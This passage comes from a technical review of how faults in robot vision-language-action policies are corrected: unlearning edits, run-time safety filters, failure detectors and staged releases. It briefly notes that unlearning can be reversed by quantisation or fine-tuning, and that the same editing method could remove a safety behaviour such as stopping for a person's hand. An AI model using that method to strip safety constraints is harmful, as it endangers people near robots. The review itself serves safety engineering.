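Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, reduced violations but also made the policy worse at its tasks. At the lowest rate, OpenVLA succeeded at 80 percent of tasks and committed violations in 11 percent of tests. At a rate 100 times higher, violations fell to 3 percent and success to 62 percent. An engineer therefore has to decide how much task success to give up for fewer violations.

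Ranjan and Polyzou also edited parts of OpenVLA separately, to find out where the unwanted behaviour was:

| Part edited | Task success (%) | Safety violations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision only | 65 | 12 |
| Projector only | 75 | 15 |
| Language layers only | 74 | 8 |
| Vision and projector | 72 | 10 |
| Vision and language layers | 70 | 6 |
| Projector and language layers | 77 | 6 |
| All three | 78 | 5 |
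| All three, without the retention terms | 64 | 4 |

No single part was enough, which supports the claim that the behaviour is spread across the network. But the projector and language layers together came within a point of the full method on both measures, so the case for the vision stage is weak. Ranjan and Polyzou say they include it mainly to reduce reliance on visual triggers. They also say that VLA-Forget does not guarantee erasure, and that benchmarks may miss longer tasks, accumulating control errors and the unusual situations real robots meet.

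### State hallucination and sparse features

VLA-Forget locates a fault only to within a few layers. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents SOUL, a method intended to find the internal signals that accompany one particular fault and train the policy to suppress them.

The fault is state hallucination, in which the robot continues as if it had reached a state it never reached. It closes its gripper on empty air, moves the empty gripper across the table and opens it over the bin. Lee and colleagues count each of these three events separately. They exclude grasps that touch the object and slip, because those show a lack of skill.

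Finding the signals is hard because a layer's output is a long list of numbers, each mixing many quantities. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the list as a larger set of features, nearly all zero at any moment, and can approximately rebuild the original list from them. Because few features are active at once, each tends to follow one recognisable thing. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example of six features with the values (0.8, 0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0.5). The three nonzero features stand for "arm approaching the bowl", "gripper closing next" and "arm going down next". The feature for "gripper near the bowl" is zero, so the policy is about to close the gripper too early.

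SOUL's autoencoder has 4,096 features and keeps the 100 most active for each patch of the image. Lee and colleagues sort recorded trials into clean successes, failures with hallucination and failures without it. For each feature, they average its activity over one region of the image, such as the gripper or the target object, and take the highest value in each trial. They then average these peaks within each group to get m_clean, m_hall and m_other. A feature's link with hallucination is

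s_hall = m_hall − ½ (m_clean + m_other)

If the three averages are 0.1 for clean successes, 0.9 for hallucinated failures and 0.3 for other failures, s_hall is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The final ranking also raises features that distinguish hallucination from other failures and lowers those linked with success. SOUL targets the five top-ranked region-feature pairs for forgetting and the five most closely linked with clean success for retention.

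The autoencoder now stays fixed while adapters change the policy. On hallucinated failures, the forget loss is the average squared activity of the five forget targets. It reaches its minimum when their activity is zero, which gives training a natural stopping point that gradient ascent lacks. On clean successes, the retain loss is minus the average activity of the five retain targets, so training increases that activity. No term directly keeps the robot's actions unchanged, so the edit can disrupt a skill that depends on features outside the retained five.

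### How well SOUL worked

Lee and colleagues tested OpenVLA on three LIBERO-Plus tasks with altered lighting and backgrounds, and pi-0.5, a later member of the pi-0 family, on six kitchen tasks in the RoboCasa simulator. The percentages fit totals of 50 and 105 trials. A clean success is one without any hallucination along the way:

| Policy and version | Trials with hallucination (%) | Task success (%) | Clean success (%) |
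|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, original | 70.0 | 26.0 | 16.0 |
| OpenVLA, gradient ascent | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, SOUL | 44.0 | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| pi-0.5, original | 40.0 | 41.9 | 39.0 |
| pi-0.5, gradient ascent | 60.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| pi-0.5, SOUL | 22.9 | 54.3 | 52.4 |

In 50 trials on a real Franka arm across both models, clean success rose by an average of 20 percentage points and failures with hallucination fell by 22. Lee and colleagues report that, across simulation and the real robot, hallucination fell by an average of 21.7 points and success rose by 22.1. These are large gains for policies that had failed most of the time, although OpenVLA still hallucinated in 44 percent of its simulated trials.

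SOUL also preserved 89 percent of what had worked before, a figure that averages tasks that had succeeded and individual steps that had been free of hallucination. It turned 40 percent of the tasks that had failed into successes. Whether the edit reduces failures overall depends on how often the robot already succeeded. If the same rates applied to a robot that makes 200 attempts a day and succeeds in 95 percent of them, the edit would repair 4 of its 10 daily failures and cause about 21 new ones. Above a success rate of about 78 percent, the edit would cause more failures than it repaired. The new failures would also fall on jobs that the customer had come to rely on, and the average does not show which ones.

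The true loss may be smaller than 11 percent. A policy like pi-0.5 starts each action from random noise, so even without an edit it might not repeat every earlier success.

How far SOUL's repair extends beyond the tested scenes depends on what the features represent. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found features that steer a robot's motion, but concluded that most features are memorised, meaning they respond only to a narrow set of recordings. They classed fewer than one in 200 of OpenVLA's features as general. Suppressing a memorised feature would fix the fault in a few familiar scenes but leave it in others.

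Ahmed and colleagues attribute this result to Swann's team averaging each camera frame into one vector before training the autoencoder. When Ahmed's team kept the parts of the frame separate, they found many features whose meaning held in new recordings. Similarly, in SOUL, Lee and colleagues reduced hallucination to 33.5 percent on average when they chose features by image region, but only to 45.8 percent when they pooled the whole image.

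### Giving the policy something else to do

Wang and colleagues' method, MoRE, trains the policy towards an acceptable alternative, so it needs examples of both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour. A small classifier learns to tell from the policy's internal features or predicted actions which of the two is under way. The classifier then stays fixed while training changes the policy to minimise

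L_retain + γ · (−log q)

where q is the probability the classifier gives to the acceptable behaviour and L_retain is the ordinary imitation error on good examples. If q rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the second term falls from 0.51 to 0.11, and it can never go below zero. MoRE applies this term only while the classifier gives the unwanted behaviour less than even odds. Once the arm has committed to passing the knife blade first, a push towards the other handover is more likely to spoil the motion than to change it. Engineers discard the classifier after the edit.

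Wang and colleagues tested MoRE on four simulated tasks, counting a trial as successful only if the robot finished in an acceptable way. MoRE raised the success rate by an average of 44 percentage points. In a navigation task for a four-legged robot, the rate rose from 50 to 84.3 percent, compared with 100 percent for a policy retrained on filtered data. The retention term alone left the rate at 49 percent, and the redirection term alone lowered it to 27 percent. MoRE depends on reliable labels for each behaviour, and Wang and colleagues warn that it is not a certified safety layer.

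Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, tested this kind of edit independently on a real arm. They trained two policies to move a cup: pi-0.5 and ACT, a smaller policy without pretraining. Of the 130 demonstrations, 30 taught the arm to release the cup in the wrong place and knock over the target. Five versions of each policy then made 20 attempts from the same starting positions:

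| Version | ACT: successes in 20 | pi-0.5: successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5 | 2 |
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 8 |
| Fine-tuned on the good demonstrations | 9 | 18 |
| Redirected towards good actions | 18 | 17 |
| Retrained without the bad demonstrations | 20 | 19 |

On both policies, redirection worked well and gradient ascent worked poorly. On pi-0.5, though, extra training on good demonstrations did as well as the edit. Neither VLA-Forget nor SOUL includes that control in its comparisons, so some of their gains might come from further training on good behaviour. In a separate comparison of 14 methods in simulation, only redirection improved task success. Task-vector subtraction, which subtracts the weight change learned from bad examples, made it much worse.

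The redirected policies still carried clear traces of the bad demonstrations. Li and colleagues measured how closely each policy could reproduce recordings, and used this to guess which ones had been in its training data. For the redirected ACT policy, the test perfectly separated the 30 bad demonstrations from recordings outside the training data, as it had for the unedited policy. The edit had changed behaviour around the moment of release, which took up 8.6 percent of the frames, and left the rest of what the policy had memorised unchanged. Someone who had asked for their data to be deleted would therefore have grounds to complain. The edit might be enough for a robot's owner, but the repair holds only in conditions like those of the training data.

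### Whether the behaviour comes back

The main attraction of a weight edit is that it lasts, and research on language models gives reason to doubt this. Developers often compress a model before installing it, so that it runs faster and fits into less memory. Quantisation does this by rounding each weight to a multiple of a fixed step:

Δ = max|w| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

Here N is the number of bits per weight and max|w| is the largest absolute weight in the block. If max|w| is 0.7 and N is 4, Δ is 0.1. An edit that moves a weight from 0.23 to 0.21 is then lost, because both values round to 0.2. With 8 bits, Δ is about 0.0055, so the two values round to different numbers and the edit is kept.

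*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) identified that rounding a model's weights to lower precision can restore knowledge that unlearning had removed. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that more than 99.9 percent of weights rounded to the same 4-bit value before and after standard unlearning. Wang, Deng and colleagues measured the effect on models that had unlearned news articles (*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, 2026). These models kept about 13 percent of the original model's knowledge of the articles at full precision, but about 54 percent after 4-bit rounding. They found that forgetting tends to hold only in a narrow region around the edited weights, so even a small shift can undo it, and they propose imitating the rounding during unlearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that most evaluations still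 test only at full precision.

Ranjan and Polyzou did test compressed versions of OpenVLA. Safety violations, in percent, changed as follows:

| Method | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| SalUn | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Gradient ascent | 5 | 12 | 16 |
| NPO | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| VLA-Forget | 5 | 6 | 8 |

VLA-Forget lost much less than gradient ascent, perhaps because it concentrates its changes in a few layers. SalUn's improvement has no obvious explanation and suggests that differences of a few points mean little. The comparison omits task success after compression, so it does not show whether the low violation rates came with a loss of skill. Keeping the adapter separate and at full precision would protect the edit from rounding, but not the base weights.

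Ordinary fine-tuning can also bring a behaviour back. *BLUR* (2025) describes language models that had unlearned hazardous biology and regained some of it after training on harmless general text. Yoon and colleagues made a model forget the names of fictional authors, then fine-tuned it on questions about other authors in the same format. This brought the forgotten names back more readily than training on different questions about the forgotten authors did, so the shared format mattered more than the shared subject. Robot policies may be especially prone to this, since a new grasping task shares most of its motions with a forgotten one, but neither the VLA-Forget nor the SOUL experiments include fine-tuning after the edit. The operator of a fleet that also learns from human corrections would need to check for the old fault after every update.

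Ranjan and Polyzou warn that changes from repeated edits could accumulate and weaken a policy's understanding of instructions or its control of the arm. They also point out that someone could use the same method to remove a safety constraint. For example, a forget set of trials in which the robot stops for a person's hand would train it not to stop. They recommend human oversight, tests on safety-critical tasks and a way to undo each edit.

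## Third view: leave the policy alone and constrain it at run time

A weight edit can fade when engineers compress the policy or fine-tune it again. Supporters of the third view leave the weights unchanged and put a separate layer between the policy and the motors. This layer checks each command and alters or blocks the dangerous ones. The simplest layers need no demonstrations or training. Engineers can read the limits the layer enforces, switch it off, and keep it when a new policy replaces the old one. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, add that engineers need not verify the layer again when the controller behind it changes.

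That controller can even be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds before an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up. The system responded to the aircraft's path towards the ground and needed no information about why the pilot had stopped flying.

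### A fallback controller and a switching rule

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents the Simplex architecture, which lets a factory install new control software while the plant is running, even if that software contains errors. The architecture usually combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified controller as a fallback, and a decision module that switches between them. According to *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008), the Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a new, complex controller for normal flight and a secondary controller that uses the well-understood control laws of the older 747.

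The decision module rejects any command that might take the machine out of its recoverable states and allows all others, so it does not have to check whether a command is right for the task. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines recoverable states as those from which the fallback can keep the machine within its limits from then on.

Suppose an arm is moving towards a glass at 0.5 m/s, the fallback brakes at 2 m/s², and the module checks every 0.05 seconds. The arm needs 0.5² / (2 · 2) = 0.0625 m to stop. When the arm is 0.10 m from the glass, another step at full speed would leave 0.075 m, which is enough to stop, so the policy keeps control. At 0.075 m, another step would leave only 0.05 m, so the module switches to the fallback.

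Engineers have to design the switching rule for each use, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out. They also need a fallback that is safe in every state where it might take over. Braking protects the glass, but it may not help if the arm is halfway through tipping a full jug.

### Slowing down near a limit

Most recent filters for robot arms do not switch controllers but adjust the policy's command. They use control barrier functions, which Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, combined with real-time optimisation. Engineers define a safety margin h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. At each step, the filter chooses the command u that minimises

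‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h

The first part keeps the command as close as possible to the policy's. The second lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero.

In one dimension, h is the distance to a barrier. If the gripper approaches at speed v, then dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ α · h. With α = 2 per second and the gripper 0.10 m away, the speed limit is 0.2 m/s. The filter reduces a commanded 0.5 m/s to 0.2 m/s and leaves a commanded 0.15 m/s unchanged. At 0.05 m, the limit falls to 0.1 m/s. A gripper that started 0.10 m away and always moved at the limit would be about 1.4 cm from the barrier after one second and, in theory, would never reach it. A larger α makes the filter intervene later. With α = 10 per second, the limit at 0.10 m would be 1 m/s.

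### Results on robot arms

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter of this kind, called AEGIS, to pi-0.5 without retraining. A vision-language model identifies the obstacle most likely to be in the way, and a detector finds it in the camera image. Depth measurements then give its position and shape. The software encloses the obstacle in one ellipsoid and the gripper in another, and h measures the gap between them. The filter's calculation takes about a third of a millisecond per step.

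The researchers tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with obstacles added near the target or in the arm's path. Each version of the policy made 1,600 simulated attempts, with these results in percent:

| Setting | Collision-free, policy alone | Collision-free, AEGIS | Task success, policy alone | Task success, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper moves without rotating | 18.7 | 77.9 | 50.9 | 68.1 |
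| Gripper moves and rotates | 17.1 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 67.5 |
| The same, Long suite only | 16.5 | 59.8 | 54.3 | 46.3 |

Average success rose because the robot knocked over fewer objects that then got in its way. On the Long suite, however, success fell by eight points. Hu and colleagues observed that a detour can take the arm into positions that the training data rarely covered, such as unusually high ones, where the policy may behave erratically.

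Hu and colleagues also prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both. With rotation allowed, 31 percent of trials still involved a collision. They attribute the collisions mainly to errors in identifying, locating or measuring the obstacle. They add that the filter guards only the gripper, so other parts of the arm can still hit something.

Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extended the filter to the wrist and forearm and made it track a moving hazard. They counted the hazard as disturbed if the robot moved it by more than a millimetre, even indirectly. Averaged over six simulated conditions with 624 trials each, the disturbance rate was 27.3 percent with the filter and 65.6 percent without it, while task success was about the same (61.4 and 62.9 percent). Direct contact fell from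 53.9 to 13.2 percent of trials. On a small real arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 trials with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 trials with the filter and 13 without it.

Better perception would remove only some of the remaining collisions. In one condition, the hazard moved 300 millimetres during the trial and the robot disturbed it 22.4 percent of the time. When the researchers gave the filter the hazard's exact shape and motion, the rate fell only to 18.4 percent. The filter has other weaknesses:

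- It only approximates how the forearm will move, and does not guard the elbow or upper arm.
- It ignores the hazard's speed. In the one-dimensional example, if a hand approaches the gripper at 0.05 m/s, the gripper's own limit should fall from 0.2 to 0.15 m/s, but this filter would still allow 0.2.
- If no command meets all the constraints, the software carries out the policy's original command and logs the event. The protection therefore disappears in some of the tightest situations, where a Simplex-style fallback would be most useful.

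Another approach applies the constraints while the policy is still generating its motion. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) does this during the steps that turn random noise into a finished action chunk. It reports 82.8 percent collision avoidance and 81.6 percent task success on SafeLIBERO, better than a barrier filter that corrects one action at a time.

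### Hazards that are hard to write as geometry

It is hard to write a formula for how close a bag of sweets is to spilling, so Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn the safety margin from images. They train a world model, a network that compresses camera images into an internal (latent) state z and predicts how an action will change that state. A classifier then gives each state a score ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure is already visible.

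A bag may still look fine when a spill has become unavoidable, so the filter needs a second quantity:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

Here z′ is the predicted next state, and V is the lowest score the robot will pass through if it does its best to avoid failure from now on. Suppose the bag looks intact and ℓ(z) is 0.8, but even the best action leads to a state where V is −0.2. Then V(z) is also −0.2, and the sweets will fall whatever the robot does. In one simulated sequence, V indicated at step 14 that two blocks were certain to topple, while the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, after the blocks had fallen.

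Before each action, the filter predicts the next state. If that state's V is above a threshold, the robot carries out the policy's action. Otherwise, a learned safety policy chooses the action. The structure resembles Simplex, except that both the fallback and the switching rule are learned and nobody has verified them.

The team tested the filter on a real Franka arm that lifted an open bag of Skittles. They had deliberately trained a poor policy on demonstrations with the bag sealed, so that it learned to lift from the wrong end. The filter reduced spills from 11 of 15 trials to 4, and in three of those four only one sweet fell out. With a good policy, one sweet fell out in 15 trials both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder the policy. In a simulated task, the filter reduced how often the robot toppled a neighbouring block from 36 to 20 percent of 50 trials.

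The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a different tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the world model recognised the similar appearance but could not predict the different motion. The filter can only prevent failures that the world model can predict, so the training data has to include failures. Here, 150 of the 1,300 recordings showed the robot spilling sweets, which is easy to stage, but collecting examples of injuries would be much harder.

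Engineers normally have to recompute V for each new kind of hazard. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by training the filter on many possible constraints, so a user can specify one at run time with an image of what to avoid. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes latent filters as indispensable for hazards that are hard to model, but notes that they lack strict guarantees and can disrupt a task by changing control abruptly.

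### Detecting a failure in progress

Failure detection is easier than filtering because the detector only has to recognise that an attempt is going wrong. The robot can then stop or call a person. Many detectors compute a score from the policy's own uncertainty or from disagreement between successive action chunks, as MoE-DAgger and a competing method do. The difficulty is choosing the threshold at which the score triggers an alarm.

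Conformal prediction, a standard statistical technique, sets this threshold from data. Engineers record n successful calibration trials, note the highest score in each and sort them from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of at most δ, the threshold is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 trials and δ = 5 percent, this is the 95th value. A new successful trial under the same conditions then has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, averaged over possible sets of calibration trials.

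The guarantee limits false alarms but not the share of failures that the detector misses, and it no longer holds if someone moves the camera. A false alarm rate of 5 percent can also be too high for a fleet. In the earlier example, fifty robots make 10,000 attempts a day, of which 20 are faulty. Such a detector could raise about 500 false alarms a day and catch at most 20 faults.

A stricter threshold can also keep the robot from finishing its task. Nakamura and colleagues tested a rival filter that blocks an action when its estimated risk is too high. Lowering the permitted risk from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced the share of trials with a toppled block only from 28 to 22 percent, while the share in which the robot toppled nothing but failed to finish rose from 4 to 70 percent.

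### Sampling several actions and choosing one

A policy that usually picks up the wrong cup may sometimes produce the right motion, so the robot can generate several action chunks and have a second network, the verifier, choose between them. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier called CoVer. It learned from successful demonstrations by matching each action sequence with the image and instruction it came from, and treating the other sequences in the same training batch as mismatches. It outputs a similarity score between a proposed action and the instruction.

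Before the task starts, a vision-language model rewords the instruction in several ways. The policy then proposes several action chunks for each wording, and CoVer scores them all against the original instruction. The system picks the wording with the highest average score, then the best chunk for that wording. If two chunks for one wording score 0.5 and 0.7, and two for another score 0.2 and 0.8, the system picks the first wording because its average is higher (0.6 versus 0.5), and carries out the chunk that scored 0.7.

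Kwok and colleagues tested CoVer with instructions deliberately worded to be difficult. In simulation, pi-0 alone succeeded 41.5 percent of the time on familiar tasks and 29.7 percent on unfamiliar ones. Adding CoVer raised success more than fine-tuning pi-0 on reworded instructions did, by 15 percentage points on familiar tasks and 12 on unfamiliar ones. Combining CoVer with fine-tuning brought success to 65.5 percent on familiar tasks and 62.0 percent on unfamiliar ones. On two tasks with a real arm, CoVer improved success by 30 and 60 points over the fine-tuned policy, which often failed to identify the right object.

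Rewording the instruction without a verifier was unreliable. With one random rewording, the robot put an eggplant in a basket 78 percent of the time but put a Red Bull can on a plate only 1 percent of the time. An older verifier with seven times as many parameters as CoVer failed to pick good actions for difficult instructions. CoVer depends on the policy's skill. On three harder simulated tasks, it raised the average success rate of pi-0.5 from 3.8 to 13.1 percent, but most of the gain came from one task, and the other two stayed below 6 percent.

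CoVer always picks the best of the available chunks, even if all of them would move the robot toward the red cup, and it scores them on how well they match the instruction, not on how dangerous they are. The main experiments used 40 chunks, and the extra sampling takes time. Generating and checking 16 chunks took 453 milliseconds and 32 took 873, compared with 63 for a single chunk.

### Steering the policy from inside

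Engineers can also change the policy's internal signals while it runs. In activation steering, they find a direction d in a layer's activity that goes with some aspect of behaviour, such as moving slowly, and replace the layer's output a with

a + βd

where β sets the strength. The weights stay the same, and setting β to zero restores the original policy. Unlike a filter, steering can change what the robot attempts rather than only block it. Lee and colleagues describe two recent approaches for VLAs, one that uses directions in the network's feed-forward layers and one that uses sparse features like those in SOUL.

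Steering is a weaker safeguard than a barrier filter because adding βd may make slow motion more likely but does not set a maximum speed. Swann and colleagues also found that most sparse features respond only to a narrow set of recordings, so a direction that works in one kitchen may do little in another.

### What the layer leaves uncorrected

A geometric filter works with distances and speeds, so it won't stop a robot that reaches for the red cup instead of the blue one without hitting anything. An engineer could put a barrier around the red cup, but it would also block the robot when someone asks for that cup.

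Other layers take meaning into account. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, contrasts fast geometric filters with slower systems such as RoboGuard, in which a language model translates written safety rules into formal logic. These systems can enforce a rule such as "never carry a knife towards a person", but only if someone has thought to write it. The filter must also be applied to the right object. In 6 of 624 trials, Agarwal and Raghunathan's vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name, so the filter guarded the wrong object, and the average collision rate did not reveal the error.

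A low violation rate can be misleading. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, built a shield that removed at least 98 percent of violations on five simulated tasks, but only by stopping the robot from completing any of them.

The fault also remains in the policy. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter corrected about a quarter of all control steps, and the policy received no information about these corrections until it generated its next chunk. If the layer fails or someone switches it off, the original behaviour returns. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend run-time assurance as extra protection, not as a substitute for some confidence in the controller. The filters tested here also lack the rated reliability that machine safety standards require of a protective stop.

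Supporters can reply that a layer does not have to be permanent to be useful. If it keeps a fault within safe bounds, the robot can stay in service while engineers prepare a lasting repair, and they can use each blocked command to identify a situation that the repair should cover. In traditional Simplex, the fallback keeps control permanently once it has taken over, but *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the neural controller after an unsafe command and can later return control to it. They demonstrated this on systems including a ground rover and an artificial pancreas, whose safety limits are much easier to write down than those of a robot arm in a kitchen. The reply is also stronger for collisions than for the wrong cup, because a layer can only contain a fault that its sensors and rules can detect.

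## Fourth view: treat every correction as a release

Any method of correction can make a robot worse. Training on corrections alone wiped out a policy's skill in the PACER tests, the SOUL edit lost some of what had worked before, and the AEGIS filter lowered success on long tasks. Supporters of the fourth view therefore treat every correction as a candidate that must pass a series of tests before it replaces the incumbent, the version in service. They argue that these tests matter more than the method of repair.

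Even a change that only smooths the robot's motion needs testing. In *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment*, Jayaraj (2026) warns that smoothing a command can cause a new failure by shifting the moment of contact or delaying a recovery movement. Jayaraj is vice president of hardware engineering and manufacturing at Four Growers, an agricultural robotics company.

A higher success rate is not enough to justify a release either. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grasping skill whose new version grips 40 percent harder and skips a check of the gripper's alignment. The new version succeeds more often, and its force stays below the hard limit, so a run-time filter would not block any single grasp. But the anomaly rate rises from 5 to 18 percent, and the rollback procedure relied on the skipped check. Engineers would notice both problems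 only by comparing the two versions before release.

The method comes from web software, where a company sends a small share of user requests to a new version and switches back if errors rise. This is harder with robots because two versions cannot control one arm at the same time, and a failed attempt can leave a broken object behind.

### What belongs in a release

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey from Shanghai AI Laboratory, illustrates a staged release with a fleet of robots that handle laboratory vials. The fleet is a worked example, not a reported deployment. Its engineers want to install a new policy for opening caps, and they begin with a release manifest, a list of everything that has to match:

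- the model weights and the image preprocessing
- the units and scaling of the actions
- the controller's code and gains, which set how strongly it reacts to an error
- the firmware of the motor drives
- the supported hardware revisions
- each robot's own calibration of its camera, tool and force sensor

The same weights can produce different motions if any of these changes. Suppose the new policy was designed for a scaling in which 1 means 10 millimetres, and it outputs 0.5. If the robot still uses the old scaling, in which 1 means 20 millimetres, the gripper moves 10 millimetres instead of 5. Controller gains affect force in a similar way. When an object blocks a finger that behaves like a spring, the force is roughly the stiffness times the distance the finger still has to travel. With 10 millimetres to go, a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre gives 5 newtons, and 2,000 gives 20.

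Each robot has to keep its own calibration, because two cameras of the same model can sit at slightly different angles. The engineers therefore approve a complete configuration, and if any part of it later changes, they repeat the tests that part could affect.

### From compatibility checks to a laboratory robot

Software first checks whether the cap-opening candidate is compatible with the robot by comparing their manifests for mismatched image formats, action units, permissions or firmware. This takes almost no time, but it cannot show whether the robot will open a cap.

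Engineers can then replay recorded camera images and compare the candidate's outputs with the incumbent's. Replay reveals crashes, invalid commands and unexpected differences. *Physical AI* points out that replay cannot show how an attempt would have ended, because different actions would have led to different images.

In simulation, the candidate's actions affect its later observations. Engineers measure success and collisions, and they can introduce faults such as an outdated position reading or a request that arrives twice. They can also run the robot's firmware on its real control electronics with a simulated arm, which exposes delays from an overloaded processor. Neither test measures the gripper's true friction, the camera's exposure or the arm's stopping distance, so the candidate that does best in simulation may still be too unreliable for use.

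Tests on a laboratory robot add the physical effects missing from earlier tests. Engineers can measure contact forces, make the gripper lose its hold and check that the arm stops safely while carrying a load. But a policy's shortcuts can still go unnoticed in a familiar laboratory, and short trials miss faults that develop with use, such as a cap that slips only after the robot's fingers have warmed up.

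### Why shadow running reveals little about manipulation

In shadow running, the candidate policy receives live images at the customer's site while the current policy controls the robot. Nobody is exposed to the candidate's mistakes, and engineers can compare the two policies' commands under real lighting and with real objects. They can check whether the candidate responds in time, whether it commands a forbidden movement and whether it would start the robot towards the wrong cup.

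However, the candidate's actions never change the scene. Suppose that at each step the incumbent moves the gripper 4 millimetres forward, and the candidate would also have moved it 1 millimetre to the left. The next image shows the gripper where the incumbent put it, so the log contains a series of 1-millimetre disagreements. We can't tell from the log whether the candidate, if it had controlled the arm, would have drifted 5 centimetres to the left after 50 steps or corrected the drift along the way.

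The same problem affects grasping. If the candidate would have closed the gripper too late and missed the vial, the next image still shows the vial in the gripper, because the incumbent grasped it. The candidate then chooses its next action as if it had made a grasp that it would have missed. Shadow running therefore hides the compounding errors that Ross and colleagues described.

Large disagreements between two policies can also be harmless. The policies may pass an obstacle on opposite sides and both reach the target. If engineers rejected every candidate that differed from the deployed policy, they would reject the correction they wanted, since its purpose is to make the robot act differently.

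### Canary release, wider release and monitoring

A canary release gives the candidate policy control of a few robots before the rest of the fleet. In the vial example, people supervise these robots while other robots keep running the old version for comparison. The engineers set acceptance criteria in advance for sample quality, completed tasks, contact forces, temperature, human interventions and recovery time. The trials include repeated cycles with warm motors, and the release expands only after the robots have experienced enough of the conditions they will face in use.

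Engineers also need separate results for each hardware configuration. Suppose 80 percent of the fleet has one gripper and 20 percent has another, and both succeed 90 percent of the time. If the update raises the first group to 95 percent and lowers the second to 80, the fleet average still rises to 92. A canary group with only the first gripper would miss the regression. A small group can also miss rare faults, and its supervisors may step in before a fault has visible consequences.

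Releasing an update more widely exposes it to more sites, objects and worn parts, but also makes it harder to tell whether the update caused a new failure. Jayaraj describes how cameras, fixtures and grippers change after a customer has accepted a robot, and how dirt builds up over weeks. On a working production line, the team first compares the last good cycle with the failed one, looking for differences in position, motor current or the fixture that holds the part. The policy may be producing the same output as when it passed its tests. This is a practitioner's account of finding faults, and it does not describe how Four Growers releases its updates.

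If a loose camera mount causes a deviation, someone should tighten the mount. *Physical AI* warns that retraining after every deviation can teach a policy to compensate for a deteriorating machine. Monitoring has to include the physical result as well as the software's own measures, because a log can show progress while the robot is visibly dragging, as Jayaraj notes. The survey also proposes tracking the cost of each valid result, including human help and ruined material. If a new version produces 93 good vials a day instead of 90 but raises the daily cost from $180 to $279, each good vial costs $3 instead of $2.

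If caps start to slip more often after the update, the engineers stop the release and take the affected robots out of service. Each robot secures its load where possible, and staff set aside any doubtful samples. The engineers then restore the earlier configuration. This is called a rollback, and it cannot recover a sample that has already spilled. Before each robot returns to work, the engineers check its calibration and run a physical test.

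### A simulated test of the whole sequence

Qin and colleagues built a prototype of such a release process for a simulated arm with three replaceable skills: grasping, aligning and placing. Every new version of a skill has to pass four compatibility checks:

- **Interface:** the existing planner can still call the skill.
- **Rules:** the existing run-time rules cover everything the new version may do.
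- **Behaviour:** success, timing, retries and anomalies stay within acceptable limits.
- **Recovery:** the robot can still stop safely, use a fallback or return to the old version.

The candidate then goes through isolated simulation, shadow running, activation and monitoring, with rollback if it misbehaves.

The researchers created 42 candidates, of which 18 were harmless improvements and 24 contained planted faults. The initial screening blocked 18 of the faulty versions and none of the good ones. The other six were borderline cases that scored close to the threshold. The team then compared three ways of handling upgrades over six rounds, repeated 15 times, with these results in the final round:

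| Measure (%) | Never upgrade | Upgrade immediately | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5 | 72.9 | 67.4 |
| Unsafe activations | 0 | 60.0 | 0 |
| Rule violations | 10.2 | 28.2 | 9.4 |

Staged release prevented all unsafe activations, but its success rate was only 1.9 points higher than with no upgrades, which is less than the variation between runs. The prototype was therefore much better at blocking bad versions than at delivering improvements.

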